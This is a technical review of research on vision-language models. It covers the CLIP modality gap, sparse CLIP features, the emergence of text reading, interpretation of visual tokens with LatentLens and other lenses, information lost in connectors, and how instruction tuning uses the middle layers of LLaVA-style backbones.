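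Schrodi and colleagues attribute the modality gap to an information imbalance (unrelated to the distance measure of that name). Captions omit much of what is in the images, so the image encoder cannot predict which details a caption will mention. In their experiments on images of digits, the gap shrank when captions described more of the digits' attributes, and it closed when captions described all of them, even if it was large at the start. On real photographs, models trained on full captions had a smaller gap than models trained on captions cut to a half or a quarter.

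An imbalance cannot be necessary, though, because Mager and colleagues' two encoders received the same kind of image. Their random alterations still made some pairs hard to match. A common factor could be a low temperature combined with pairs that the model cannot match both correctly and confidently. Liang and colleagues' simulation fits this account, because removing the mismatched pairs eliminated the force that kept the two groups apart.

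Initialisation may still matter. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that, under certain conditions, training preserves an initial gap even when every match is correct. Suppose all image vectors share a component a along some direction, and all text vectors share a component b. This adds the constant ab to every dot product. The constant cancels out of the loss, so changing a or b would not lower the loss. Their analysis assumes that training moves the vectors directly, whereas in a real encoder every weight update moves many vectors together. That difference may be why Schrodi and colleagues could close a large initial gap.

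A smaller gap does not by itself make a better model. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs, sometimes replacing part of the mismatched image-caption pairs with pairs of images or pairs of captions. They then tested zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model chooses the class name most similar to each photograph without any labelled examples. The last column gives the average precision of linear probes for 80 kinds of object.

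| Fine-tuning | Gap | ImageNet accuracy | Object probes, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, learned temperature | 0.88 | 51.9 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 15.5 | 70.5 |
| 1% same-modality pairs | 0.12 | 54.0 | 17.9 |
| 50% same-modality pairs | 0.05 | 46.3 | 28.9 |

Raising the temperature nearly eliminated the gap and greatly improved probe scores, but ruined zero-shot classification. The probes were trained alongside the encoder at a fixed learning rate, and vectors squeezed into a narrow cone are hard to separate that way, so the low probe scores in the first row don't show that object information was missing.

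Other studies also find no simple link between the gap and performance. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but zero-shot performance did not follow the same pattern. Chowers and colleagues find that closing the gap after training makes a model's choices more stable under small disturbances without changing its ordinary accuracy. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's consequences and remedies vary by task.

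The gap between images and text concerns the single vector per image that enters the contrastive loss. In the CLIP model behind LLaVA-1.5, this vector has 768 numbers. The connector receives the patch vectors instead, so a gap inside a VLM has to be measured separately.

### Sparse CLIP

The individual numbers in an ordinary CLIP vector rarely have a clear meaning. Rotating all image and text vectors in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss does not depend on the choice of axes.

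To remove this freedom, Qin and colleagues set negative numbers in the output to zero and widened the output from 768 to 55,296 numbers. Two vectors without negative numbers have a similarity of zero only if no dimension is active in both. Training therefore pushes unrelated images and captions onto different dimensions, and a wide output has room for them. In small trials, removing negative numbers without widening the output lowered accuracy.

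They then trained two full-size models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs for about six passes. In the sparser model, only 0.47% of the dimensions, about 260, are active for a typical input. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 77.0%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model. It is worse at finding the right caption for a photograph (57.0% compared with 62.7%).

The researchers called each dimension a feature and interpreted it by listing the words and images that activated it most, out of 98,619 words and 80,000 images. They did this for checkpoints at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training.

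Researchers measured how much of each feature's activation came from images and how much from text. After 1% of training, most features already responded to both, in nearly the same distribution as at the end. The main difference was that features were active about ten times as often. This result describes the features as a whole, and 1% of this run is about 130 million pairs, so some features could have first responded only to images or only to text and then merged before the first checkpoint.

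The design also favours this result. A dimension active only for images adds nothing to the similarity between any image and any caption, so training encourages the use of each dimension for both. A feature that responds to both may still respond to different content in each. Qin and colleagues support the stronger claim, that the content is the same, with examples in which the top words and images at 1% match well.

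The evidence that features change meaning also consists of examples:

- One feature responded to red fruits and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, a plant that bears them.
- Another went from goatees to the actor Ryan Gosling and then to the footballer David Beckham. A different feature took over Gosling at the same time.
- A third began with eye make-up and ended with conjunctivitis, though some make-up images still activated it.
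- A fourth began with groups of sports pictures, narrowed to football, and became a feature for Lionel Messi.

Qin and colleagues do not count how many of the 55,296 features change in this way, and they leave open whether learning or noise drives the changes. The Gosling example shows that a concept can stay in the model but move to another dimension, where a fixed probe could miss it. Top-ranked examples also describe a feature less well early in training, when it is active for many more inputs.

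A VLM built on the sparser encoder performed about as well as one built on the ordinary encoder, scoring 48.5 against 48.9 on questions about text in images and 70.6 against 67.2 on diagrams. The two encoders may still learn differently, and Qin and colleagues say that insights from the sparse models do not transfer directly to ordinary ones. They also cite a study that trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split vectors into many rarely active features, on ordinary CLIP. Most of those features responded only to images or only to text. The early appearance of shared features is therefore still a hypothesis for ordinary encoders.

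### When abilities appear

Tang and colleagues measured broad changes during CLIP training, which do not show when any particular ability develops. The best evidence on when models learn to read text in images comes from Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*. They trained CLIP models on 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion samples, saving 32 evenly spaced checkpoints per run. They tested the models on 3,000 generated images, each showing a written caption, and measured how often the model ranked the matching caption first among the text candidates (Recall@1).

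ImageNet accuracy rose gradually from the start, but text reading stayed near zero until about 200 million samples and then rose sharply. The sharp rise came at the same point in all three runs, although the shortest was then nearly finished and the longest was less than one sixth complete. The position in the learning-rate schedule is therefore unlikely to explain it. In 114 public models with different designs and training data, text reading likewise appeared only at an ImageNet accuracy of around 40%.

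Recall@1 could exaggerate the jump, because the score doesn't change when the right caption climbs from rank 1,500 to rank 2. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a study of language models, cites the argument that such all-or-nothing measures make abilities seem to appear suddenly, although its own results support real jumps. ImageNet accuracy rose smoothly even though it also counts only the top choice. However, ImageNet classes vary greatly in difficulty, so a model may master them one after another, while captions written on images may all become readable at about the same time.

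The median rank of the right caption at each checkpoint would show whether progress was already under way before the jump. A probe for the written word would also show this. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained such probes on fully trained CLIP models, and they identified the word with over 99% accuracy at the last layer.

The models learned later and more slowly to match an image of a written caption to a photograph of the same scene. After a billion samples, recall@1 on this task was only about 10%, compared with over 70% for matching images of captions to text. Park and colleagues suggest that the models partly match letter patterns without representing what the caption means. The training data would encourage this, because many web captions repeat words that appear in the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that models learn to spot text from such pairs, so the 200-million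 mark may depend on how common these pairs are in the data. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes text reading as improving steadily over the course of the project, not within one training run.

Models also seem to learn spatial relations after objects, at least in a toy setting. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained a model on one-dimensional, ten-pixel images containing one or two objects. The model first learned to recognise single objects in new positions, then the order of familiar pairs in new positions, and finally the order of pairs it had never seen together. Training on more kinds of objects improved this last ability, but training on more arrangements of the same objects had little effect. Because the images were so small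 and the sentence pattern was fixed, the experiment shows an order of learning but not when a full-size encoder would reach each step.

Some properties peak early in training and then decline. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) followed one CLIP model from random weights to epoch 65. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, kept rising. Its agreement with people's ratings of image distortions, its preference for texture over shape, and its sensitivity to noise all peaked in the first epochs and then fell gradually. The paper proposes a shared mechanism because these three curves correlate, but any curves that peak early and then fall will correlate, and the paper followed only one training run.

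Other structure is partly present before training. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general concept such as "dog" lies closer to its subtypes than to unrelated concepts, and measured the share of unrelated concepts that came too close. For image vectors, this share fell from 27.9% with random weights to 2.95% after training. With random weights and a randomly shuffled hierarchy, it was 56.8%. Raw pixels gave 26.5%, so the untrained encoder mostly preserved an order that the photographs already had. Text vectors had a far higher share than image vectors before training and a low share afterwards. The study compares only untrained and finished models, so it doesn't show when during training the image or text vectors changed.

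## Training the connector while the language model stays frozen

A contrastively trained image encoder produces patch vectors that no language model has processed. LLaVA-1.5's developers joined one to Vicuna by first training only the connector. After this stage, a LLaVA model could already name the colour of a shirt, even though its language model had been trained only on text and visual tokens correspond to no word in its vocabulary. To explain this, researchers have compared visual tokens with the vectors that a language model uses for text.

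### One matrix between two frozen models

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, reduced the connector to a single matrix. Their method, LiMBeR, uses this matrix to convert an image encoder's vectors into inputs for GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, and changes no other weights. They trained one matrix per encoder for 15,000 steps on captioned web images. The encoders differed in how much language their own training had involved. CLIP had learned from captions, a ResNet from class labels, and BEiT from filling in hidden parts of images, without any text.

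| Encoder | Caption score | Questions correct (%) | Animal named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3 | 59 |
| ResNet | 36.2 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEiT | 22.3 | 31.7 | 13 |
| ResNet with random weights | 4.8 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| No image | – | 37.0 | – |

The caption score, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption uses informative words that people also used for the same image. CLIP scored 54.9, compared with 47.5 for a model in which training also changed the encoder and small modules inside GPT-J. The captions therefore show that a matrix can pass on a good deal of an image's content. The question-answering results are much weaker evidence, because with four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored only about 3 points lower without any image than with CLIP. An untrained encoder was slightly better than no image.

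When BEiT's captions named the wrong animal, it was usually a related one. On a similarity scale based on distance in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree, the wrong and right animals averaged 0.80, compared with about 0.4 for random nouns. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEiT passes on coarse visual properties but not exact categories. But two random animals would also score well above 0.4, because they share much of their branch of the tree. Linear probes found less information about fine categories in BEiT's vectors than in the other encoders', so the matrix is probably not the main cause of the errors.

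Jung, Yu and Shim (2025), in *Prompt the Unseen*, tested whether a connector merely learns a list of objects and their names. They split the object names in Visual Genome into 1,780 for training and 1,246 for testing, grouped so that the two sets had little overlap in meaning. They trained only a linear connector between CLIP and Llama-3.2-3B. The training images could contain the held-out objects, but the names of those objects never appeared as answers during training. With four options, the model chose correctly 84.2% of the time for trained names and 74.2% for held-out ones. Accuracy was almost as high when DINOv2, which learned without text, replaced CLIP (84.2% and 72.7%).

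Jung and colleagues describe the connector trained with CLIP as keeping 88% of its accuracy on new objects. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the connector keeps 83% of its advantage over chance. With a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 69%. In both cases, most of what the connector learned extends to new objects, which would not happen if it had only memorized a list of names.

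None of this shows that visual tokens resemble words. Training adjusts the connector only to make the language model output the right words, and vectors unlike any found in ordinary text might also do that.

### Three ways to read a visual token

A lens interprets a hidden state by finding the most similar vectors in a reference set whose meaning is known. For a hidden state h at an image position, researchers have used three reference sets:

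- The embedding lens uses the backbone's input vocabulary. It ranks each word w by cos(h, e), where e is the vector that the backbone receives when it reads w.
- The logit lens uses the output vocabulary matrix. It ranks w by h · u, where u is the row of that matrix for w.
- LatentLens uses words in context. It ranks stored hidden states r by cos(h, r), where each r comes from a word in a real sentence that the same backbone has processed.

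*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third method. In one example, a patch showing part of a clock tower matches the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The stored hidden state for "clocks" also reflects the tower and the gold, unlike the input vector, which is the same in every sentence.

The logit lens has a different drawback. It uses the output matrix, which predicts the next token, so it may return a likely continuation instead of the content of a patch. For one patch in a picture of written text, LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

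Earlier work relied mainly on the two vocabulary lenses. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* found that LLaVA's visual tokens become easier to read in later layers, and that removing the tokens that cover an object reduced the model's accuracy at identifying it by more than 70%. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) recovered more object names with the embedding lens than with the logit lens in the early and middle layers of several released VLMs. They counted a name as found if it was among the five nearest words for any visual token in the image. This test is lenient, because picking five random words for each of 576 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would include a given name up to 9% of the time.

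### The LatentLens experiments

Krojer and colleagues trained nine connectors, one for each combination of three backbones (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B) and three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). Each connector was a three-layer network trained on 96,000 images with long captions, while the encoder and backbone stayed frozen. For the reference set, they ran about 3 million short descriptions from Visual Genome through each backbone and stored hidden states from eight layers.

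They then tested 100 random patches for each model and layer. They gave GPT-5 the image with the patch marked and the five nearest words. GPT-5 counted the token as interpretable if at least one word named something in the patch, was loosely related to the patch, or named something elsewhere in the image.

Averaged over all layers of 15 VLMs, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine controlled models, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% across layers. Results for the embedding lens depended heavily on the backbone, with 34% to 62% for OLMo but less than 20% for Qwen2. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine models and reached 60% to 80% only in the late layers of the OLMo models.

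The other six VLMs were released models. LatentLens found 86% of tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D, 78% in Molmo-72B, 55% to 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33% to 35% in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Size alone can't explain the low scores, because Molmo-72B is the largest of the six. Training had changed the backbones of these models, so their results show how widely the method works but not what a frozen backbone receives.

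Readable visual tokens do not guarantee good captions. For four of the controlled models, the table shows average readability across layers and the score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o gave their captions.

| Backbone and encoder | Logit lens (%) | LatentLens (%) | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 62.3 | 6.95 |
| Llama3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 77.4 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 74.3 | 6.77 |
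| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 72.3 | 6.60 |

Llama3 wrote much worse captions with DINOv2 than with SigLIP, although the visual tokens from DINOv2 were easier to read. Across all backbones, caption scores averaged 4.4 with DINOv2 and 6.8 with the other two encoders. A token can match the word "building" and pass the test even if it lacks the details that a good caption needs.

### How strict the test is

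The researchers compared GPT-5's judgments with their own on 1,020 cases. The two agreed 84.4% of the time, while chance would produce about 51% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68. GPT-5 therefore applies the criteria much as people do, but the criteria could still be too generous.

Another of the paper's experiments serves as a baseline. After only 100 training steps, when the connector had seen 800 images, 11.7% of tokens were interpretable. This is the closest the paper comes to testing an untrained connector, and the low rate shows that GPT-5 does not accept just any words.

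The other baseline, a connector that Krojer and colleagues trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, is less reassuring. By their measure, 38% of its tokens were interpretable, more than the embedding lens's average over the 15 VLMs. The matching words were a few generic ones like "upper", "background" and "outside", which suit almost any picture. A better baseline would show GPT-5 the words retrieved for a different image and subtract the share it accepts. LatentLens would probably still find image-specific content in many tokens, because the gap between 68% and 38% is large.

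The exact words also depend on the random seed. When the researchers repeated a run with a different seed, the share of interpretable tokens changed by only 0.4 points, but on average only 2.5 of a token's five nearest words stayed the same. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix changed the share by 0.2 points, so the tokens don't need the extra layers to be readable.

Some visual tokens may be unreadable because they carry no image-specific content. Fan and colleagues found that this is true of about 40% of visual tokens at the backbone's input. Some of these are attention sinks, tokens that attract attention but hardly vary between images. Deleting the sinks from LLaVA-1.5 barely changed its average benchmark score (from 52.7 to 52.8). The remaining 60% is close to the share of tokens that were readable with LatentLens in this model, though the two studies may not have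 identified the same tokens.

### When readability appears during training

Krojer and colleagues repeated the training for OLMo with CLIP and saved four checkpoints. Layer 0 is the connector's output, before the backbone processes it.

| Training step | Images seen | Interpretable in layers 0–1 (%) | Interpretable in later layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 67.0 | 17.0 |
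| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

With 100 patches per layer, the small decline after step 6,000 could be due to chance, but the earlier changes are far too large for that. The researchers suggest that alignment forms at the backbone's input and reaches the deeper layers later. But the backbone is frozen, so its layers cannot have learned anything between steps 1,000 and 6,000. The connector's output must have changed so that the tokens stayed readable as they passed through the same layers.

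The length of the vectors may have changed. Each layer normalises its input before computing what to add to the hidden state, so the size of the addition does not grow with the length of the state. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the cosine between the old and new states is 0.71 for a state of length 5 and 0.999 for a state of length 100. In the finished models, visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. If they were much shorter at step 1,000, the early layers could have turned them away from their readable directions. Measuring their lengths at the four checkpoints would test this explanation.

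### Early visual tokens and middle-layer text

LatentLens also shows which layer a visual token's nearest words come from. For OLMo with SigLIP, most matches for the connector's output came from layer 8. For Qwen2 with SigLIP, visual tokens at every depth were most similar to words from layer 16. The six released models followed the same pattern, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap.

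They attribute this to the processing a visual token has already been through. A word enters the backbone as a fixed vector, and several layers then adapt it to its sentence. A patch vector already reflects the rest of the image when it enters, so it may resemble a word that has been through those layers. The stored set begins at layer 1 and doesn't include the input vocabulary, but the embedding lens's low scores for Qwen2 also suggest that visual tokens are not simply copies of input words.

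Visual tokens also change little inside the frozen language models. Their cosine similarity to the connector's output often stays above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while the corresponding figure for text tokens often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. The researchers take this as further evidence that visual tokens arrive already processed, but the large norms of their vectors could produce the same result. High readability at many layers is also not independent confirmation, because reading a token twice when it has hardly changed between layers 0 and 8 mostly repeats one measurement.

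### The evidence for later alignment

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion with a similar model. They connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small text-only model with 26 layers, and trained only a matrix between them. They then interpreted the visual tokens using existing sparse autoencoders, one for each layer, trained on Gemma's text representations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features.

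At every layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the visual tokens and the fraction of its features that were active. They also took the three most active features for an image, leaving out very common ones, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image. All three measures converged around layer 18. The researchers conclude that visual tokens don't match language features in the early layers.

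The reconstruction error is the least reliable of the three, because it is a squared distance. If one vector is ten times as long as another in the same direction, the same relative error gives a squared error 100 times as large. Long visual tokens could therefore look badly misaligned even if their directions matched text. The feature descriptions are better evidence, because they have to fit the image.

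*Line of Sight* also found that images and text shared more features in deeper layers of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose backbone had been trained on images. The researchers trained new autoencoders on a mixture of images and text at five layers from 8 to 24. The proportion of features that human raters judged to have the same meaning in both increased with depth.

The same paper tested whether these directions affect the model's descriptions. For pairs of ImageNet classes, the researchers subtracted one class's average image representation from the other's and added the difference at every image position. When they pushed a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic scene. The edits worked best in early layers. Differences derived from the class names, using either the output matrix or the names' hidden states at the same layer, worked no better than a random vector.

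### How reference vectors could explain the disagreement

| Method | Comparison for a visual token at layer l | Where tokens match |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Input word vectors | Varies by backbone |
| Logit lens | Output word vectors | Mostly late layers |
| Text-trained autoencoders | Text features of layer l | From about layer 18 of 26 |
| LatentLens | Words in context from eight layers | From the connector's output |

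Suppose the input vector for "clocks" is (1, 0), and by a middle layer the word's hidden state has become (0.2, 1). The connector turns a patch showing a clock into (0.1, 1), and the backbone leaves it unchanged. The visual token's cosine similarity is 0.10 with the text at the input and over 0.99 with the text at the middle layer. An autoencoder trained on each layer's text would show alignment emerging with depth, even though only the text representation changes, while LatentLens would show it from the start.

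Both results could therefore be correct. The same argument might explain why class names failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT, because one set of vectors came from text at the same layer and the other from the output matrix. But the studies also used different models and different standards for a match. LatentLens accepts one loosely related word out of five, whereas Venhoff and colleagues require a strong match.

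The backbone itself could also cause similarity to increase with depth. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* replaced the connector's output in 13 VLMs with random vectors of the same lengths. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points, but four common measures of similarity between image and text, including CKA, did not reliably distinguish the noise from real visual tokens. The paper attributes this failure mainly to the small network in each layer, which pushes image and text vectors towards the same few directions.

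The autoencoders' reconstruction error might therefore also decrease for noise. This would not explain the feature descriptions that match the image, or LatentLens's results at layer 0, where the backbone has not yet processed the visual tokens. However, the same paper found that, at every layer, the leading directions of the connector's output were hardly closer to those of text than random directions were. That measure compares all the visual tokens with all the words of a question, while LatentLens searches millions of candidates for the best match to one token. A token could have a close match even if the two sets differ overall.

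A direct test would apply each layer's autoencoder to the frozen Gemma model's visual tokens from all the other layers, after rescaling the tokens to the usual length of text vectors. If a middle-layer autoencoder found features that fit the image in the connector's output, the late alignment would be a result of using same-layer references. If no autoencoder found such features in tokens from before about layer 18, the backbone's processing would be creating the match, and LatentLens's standard would look too lenient. Running the same test on random vectors and mismatched images would show how often each method finds matches by chance.

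That experiment would still not show that the backbone uses the resemblance. Krojer and colleagues say they do not know whether the words LatentLens finds influence the model's output. They tried deleting either readable or unreadable tokens, but considered the results too preliminary to report. A stronger test would repeat the steering experiment by taking vectors from text at middle layers and adding them to image positions in early layers. If the middle-layer vector for "pizza" changed the description, which the early-layer vector failed to do, the backbone would be using a representation that images and text share.

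In a related intervention, Fan and colleagues report that visual tokens can skip the early layers and enter the backbone directly at a middle one, even for visually demanding tasks that benefit from processing inside the backbone. This fits the idea that the tokens arrive in a middle-layer form, but the same result would be expected if the early layers made little difference to such long vectors. The result also comes from released VLMs, so it doesn't settle what happens with a frozen backbone.

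### What the connector discards

A connector could make visual tokens easier for a language model to use while losing visual detail. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared image vectors before and after the connectors of LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. They measured neighbourhood overlap, the share of an image's nearest neighbours that stay the same. They also trained a network to reconstruct each original patch vector from the connector's output.

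The overlap and retrieval columns below come from photographs of 200 bird species. Retrieval is the percentage of photographs for which a search among the five nearest images succeeds. The reconstruction error comes from COCO, a set of everyday photographs.

| Model | Numbers per image, before → after | Overlap | Retrieval before (%) | Retrieval after (%) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
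| LLaVA | 590,000 → 2,359,000 | 0.40 | 21.8 | 17.2 | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 664,000 → 262,000 | 0.39 | 30.8 | 25.3 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 737,000 → 516,000 | 0.08 | 11.7 | 26.4 | 1.069 |

On other photographs, neighbour overlap for LLaVA and Idefics2 was around 50%, with a maximum of 61.6%. Qwen2.5-VL's connector replaced almost all the neighbours but more than doubled retrieval, so a change of neighbours is not necessarily a loss. LLaVA's retrieval fell by about a fifth, but the low reconstruction error shows that most of the original vector can be recovered. Its connector seems to make differences between birds less prominent without erasing them.

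The reconstruction errors are hard to compare between models because Li and colleagues used a simple network for LLaVA and a transformer for the other two, whose connectors reduce the number of vectors. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, its error rose from about 0.05 to 0.23 with the same connector. The researchers standardised the vectors, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1 if the error is averaged per number, as its size suggests. In that case, the network for Qwen2.5-VL recovered practically nothing. This is more plausibly a failure of the network than a total loss of visual information, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two.

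Comparisons within one model avoid part of this problem. On questions from blind and low-vision users, LLaVA was less accurate when the patches relevant to the answer had high reconstruction errors, but not when irrelevant patches did. In one example, LLaVA misread a number, and the patches showing its digit were among the ten worst reconstructed. For captions, the link was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2. These correlations don't prove that the connector caused the mistakes, because patches that are hard to reconstruct may also be hard to interpret for other reasons, such as small print.

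All three connectors come from finished VLMs, so the measurements combine the effects of every training stage. For LLaVA-1.5, researchers could isolate the effect of connector training by repeating the measurements on a randomly initialised connector and on the publicly released connector from before instruction tuning.

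## Instruction tuning and the middle layers of the language model

Instruction tuning is the first stage that trains LLaVA-1.5's language backbone on images. Until then, the connector has to produce visual tokens that a text-only model can use. Palacios and colleagues examined where in the backbone this training matters, using two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, along with InternVL2-8B, Cambrian-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. They conclude that tuning connects images to middle layers that already represent the meaning of text. They have strong evidence that tuned models use images in the middle layers, but weaker evidence that tuning has to change those layers.

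### Where tuned models use the image

Palacios and colleagues ran two interventions. Attention knockout stops text positions from attending to image positions in a chosen range of layers. Layer skipping does the same and also copies each image position's hidden state from the start of the range to the end. If layer skipping covers layers 0 to 5, text positions can first attend to the image at layer 6, where the visual tokens are still exactly as the connector produced them.

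The researchers used 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. They rescaled the scores so that the unmodified model scores 1 and the same model with the image removed from every layer scores 0. Skipping the first six layers left all models above 0.9, and scores reached 0 only when the skipped range extended to about half the network. When they skipped five layers at a time, scores fell most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Skipping layers at either end of the network had no effect.

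With text-only prompts, skipping a few early layers reduced performance almost to chance. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble pieces of words into words and phrases, a step visual tokens don't need. This fits the LatentLens finding that visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers. But the comparison is uneven. A text-only prompt has no image positions, so skipping layers disrupts the question itself. A fairer test would skip the early layers only at the positions of a caption.

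In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both interventions hurt performance at the same depths. Most of the loss from layer skipping may therefore come from the blocked attention, and little from the missing updates at the image positions. *ViCA* (2026), which proposes a more efficient VLM design, supports this. It stopped all updates to LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens but let the text positions attend to them in every layer, and the model kept 98.8% of its accuracy. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, by contrast, blocking attention between layers 6 and 12 did no harm but layer skipping did, so this model does process its visual tokens in the backbone before the text positions attend to them.

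### From the class to the answer letter

To find out what the models represent at these depths, Palacios and colleagues turned seven image classification datasets into questions with ten lettered options. The classes included dishes, flowers, scenes and textures. They reassigned the letters for each photograph, so "dog" might be option A for one and option C for another. For each prompt, they took the hidden state at the last token and measured what share of its 30 nearest neighbours came from photographs of the same class.

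This share peaked at about 0.9, roughly 40% to 50% of the way through the network, and fell below 0.4 in the late layers, where photographs with the same correct letter lie close together instead. The share would be about 0.1 if the late layers grouped photographs only by letter, so they still group them partly by class.

| Model | Backbone layers | Skipping does most damage | Class grouping peaks | Linear probe levels off |
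|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | around 8 | 12 | around 14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 36 | around 16 | 20 | around 20 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | around 12 | 16 | around 16 |

In all three models, the grouping peaks about four layers after the point where skipping the image hurts performance most. We would expect this order if the text positions collect information from the image and the last position then uses it to represent the class.

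The last column comes from four multiple-choice benchmarks. At the listed layers, a linear probe on the last token was already about as accurate as the whole model, while the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix, reached that accuracy only in later layers. Palacios and colleagues infer that the answer is linearly separable by the middle of the network and that later layers convert it into a form the output matrix can use. As with the arrow diagrams, though, the probe might combine evidence that the model has not yet combined. If the probe and the model made the same mistakes, that would be better evidence that the probe reads the model's own answer.

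### Images and captions before and after tuning

These experiments used models that had already been tuned. To measure what tuning changed, Palacios and colleagues paired each image question with a text-only version in which a caption replaced the image. People wrote the captions for two datasets, and Qwen3-VL generated them for three others. The researchers compared the two versions' hidden states at the last token using information imbalance, which is near 0 when closeness in one space predicts closeness in the other and near 1 when the spaces are unrelated.

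After tuning, the imbalance in the middle layers was much lower in both directions. Agreement was strongest at layers 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 16 to 22 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B. Text kept an advantage in later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 27 of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. In those layers, closeness between two captioned prompts predicted closeness between the matching image prompts better than the reverse.

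Both prompts in a pair end with the same question, which inflates the agreement. Two questions about colours may be neighbours in both spaces even if the model ignores the image and the caption. Tuning might also make the model process questions more uniformly, which would lower the imbalance without changing how it represents images. Pairing each image with the caption of a different image would show how much of the agreement comes from the question.

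Another analysis of LLaVA-1.5-7B avoids this problem. It compares the average hidden state over the last 173 of the 576 image positions with the average over the caption's tokens. These image positions come before the question, so the question cannot affect them. The table shows the mean imbalance of the two directions.

| Layers compared, image and text | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
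| Early (1–5) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Middle (6–17) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Late (18–32) | 0.13 | 0.14 |

At these positions, images and captions agree best in the late layers, as they did before the backbone was trained on images. Venhoff and colleagues similarly found that visual tokens match a frozen model's text features from about layer 18 of 26. Tuning increased agreement in the early and middle layers and left it almost unchanged in the late ones. The largest relative drop, from 0.44 to 0.29, was between images in the middle layers and text in the late layers. Tuning seems to produce in earlier layers the agreement that the frozen backbone reached only in its late layers. Agreement is best in the middle layers only at the end of the prompt.

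### Tuning only some of the layers

If tuning works mainly by changing the middle layers, it should succeed when only those layers can change. Palacios and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, training either the middle layers of the language model or all its other layers. They also trained the connector in every run, the image encoder in the LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 runs, and the input and output vocabularies in the runs that froze the middle layers. The table shows results on 20 benchmarks as percentages of those from tuning all layers.

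| | LLaVA-1.5: layers 6–16 | LLaVA-1.5: other layers | OneVision-1.5: layers 8–25 | OneVision-1.5: other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone layers trained | 11 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Multiple choice | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching captions to images | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All 20 benchmarks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
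| Training time | 86.1 | 92.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 |

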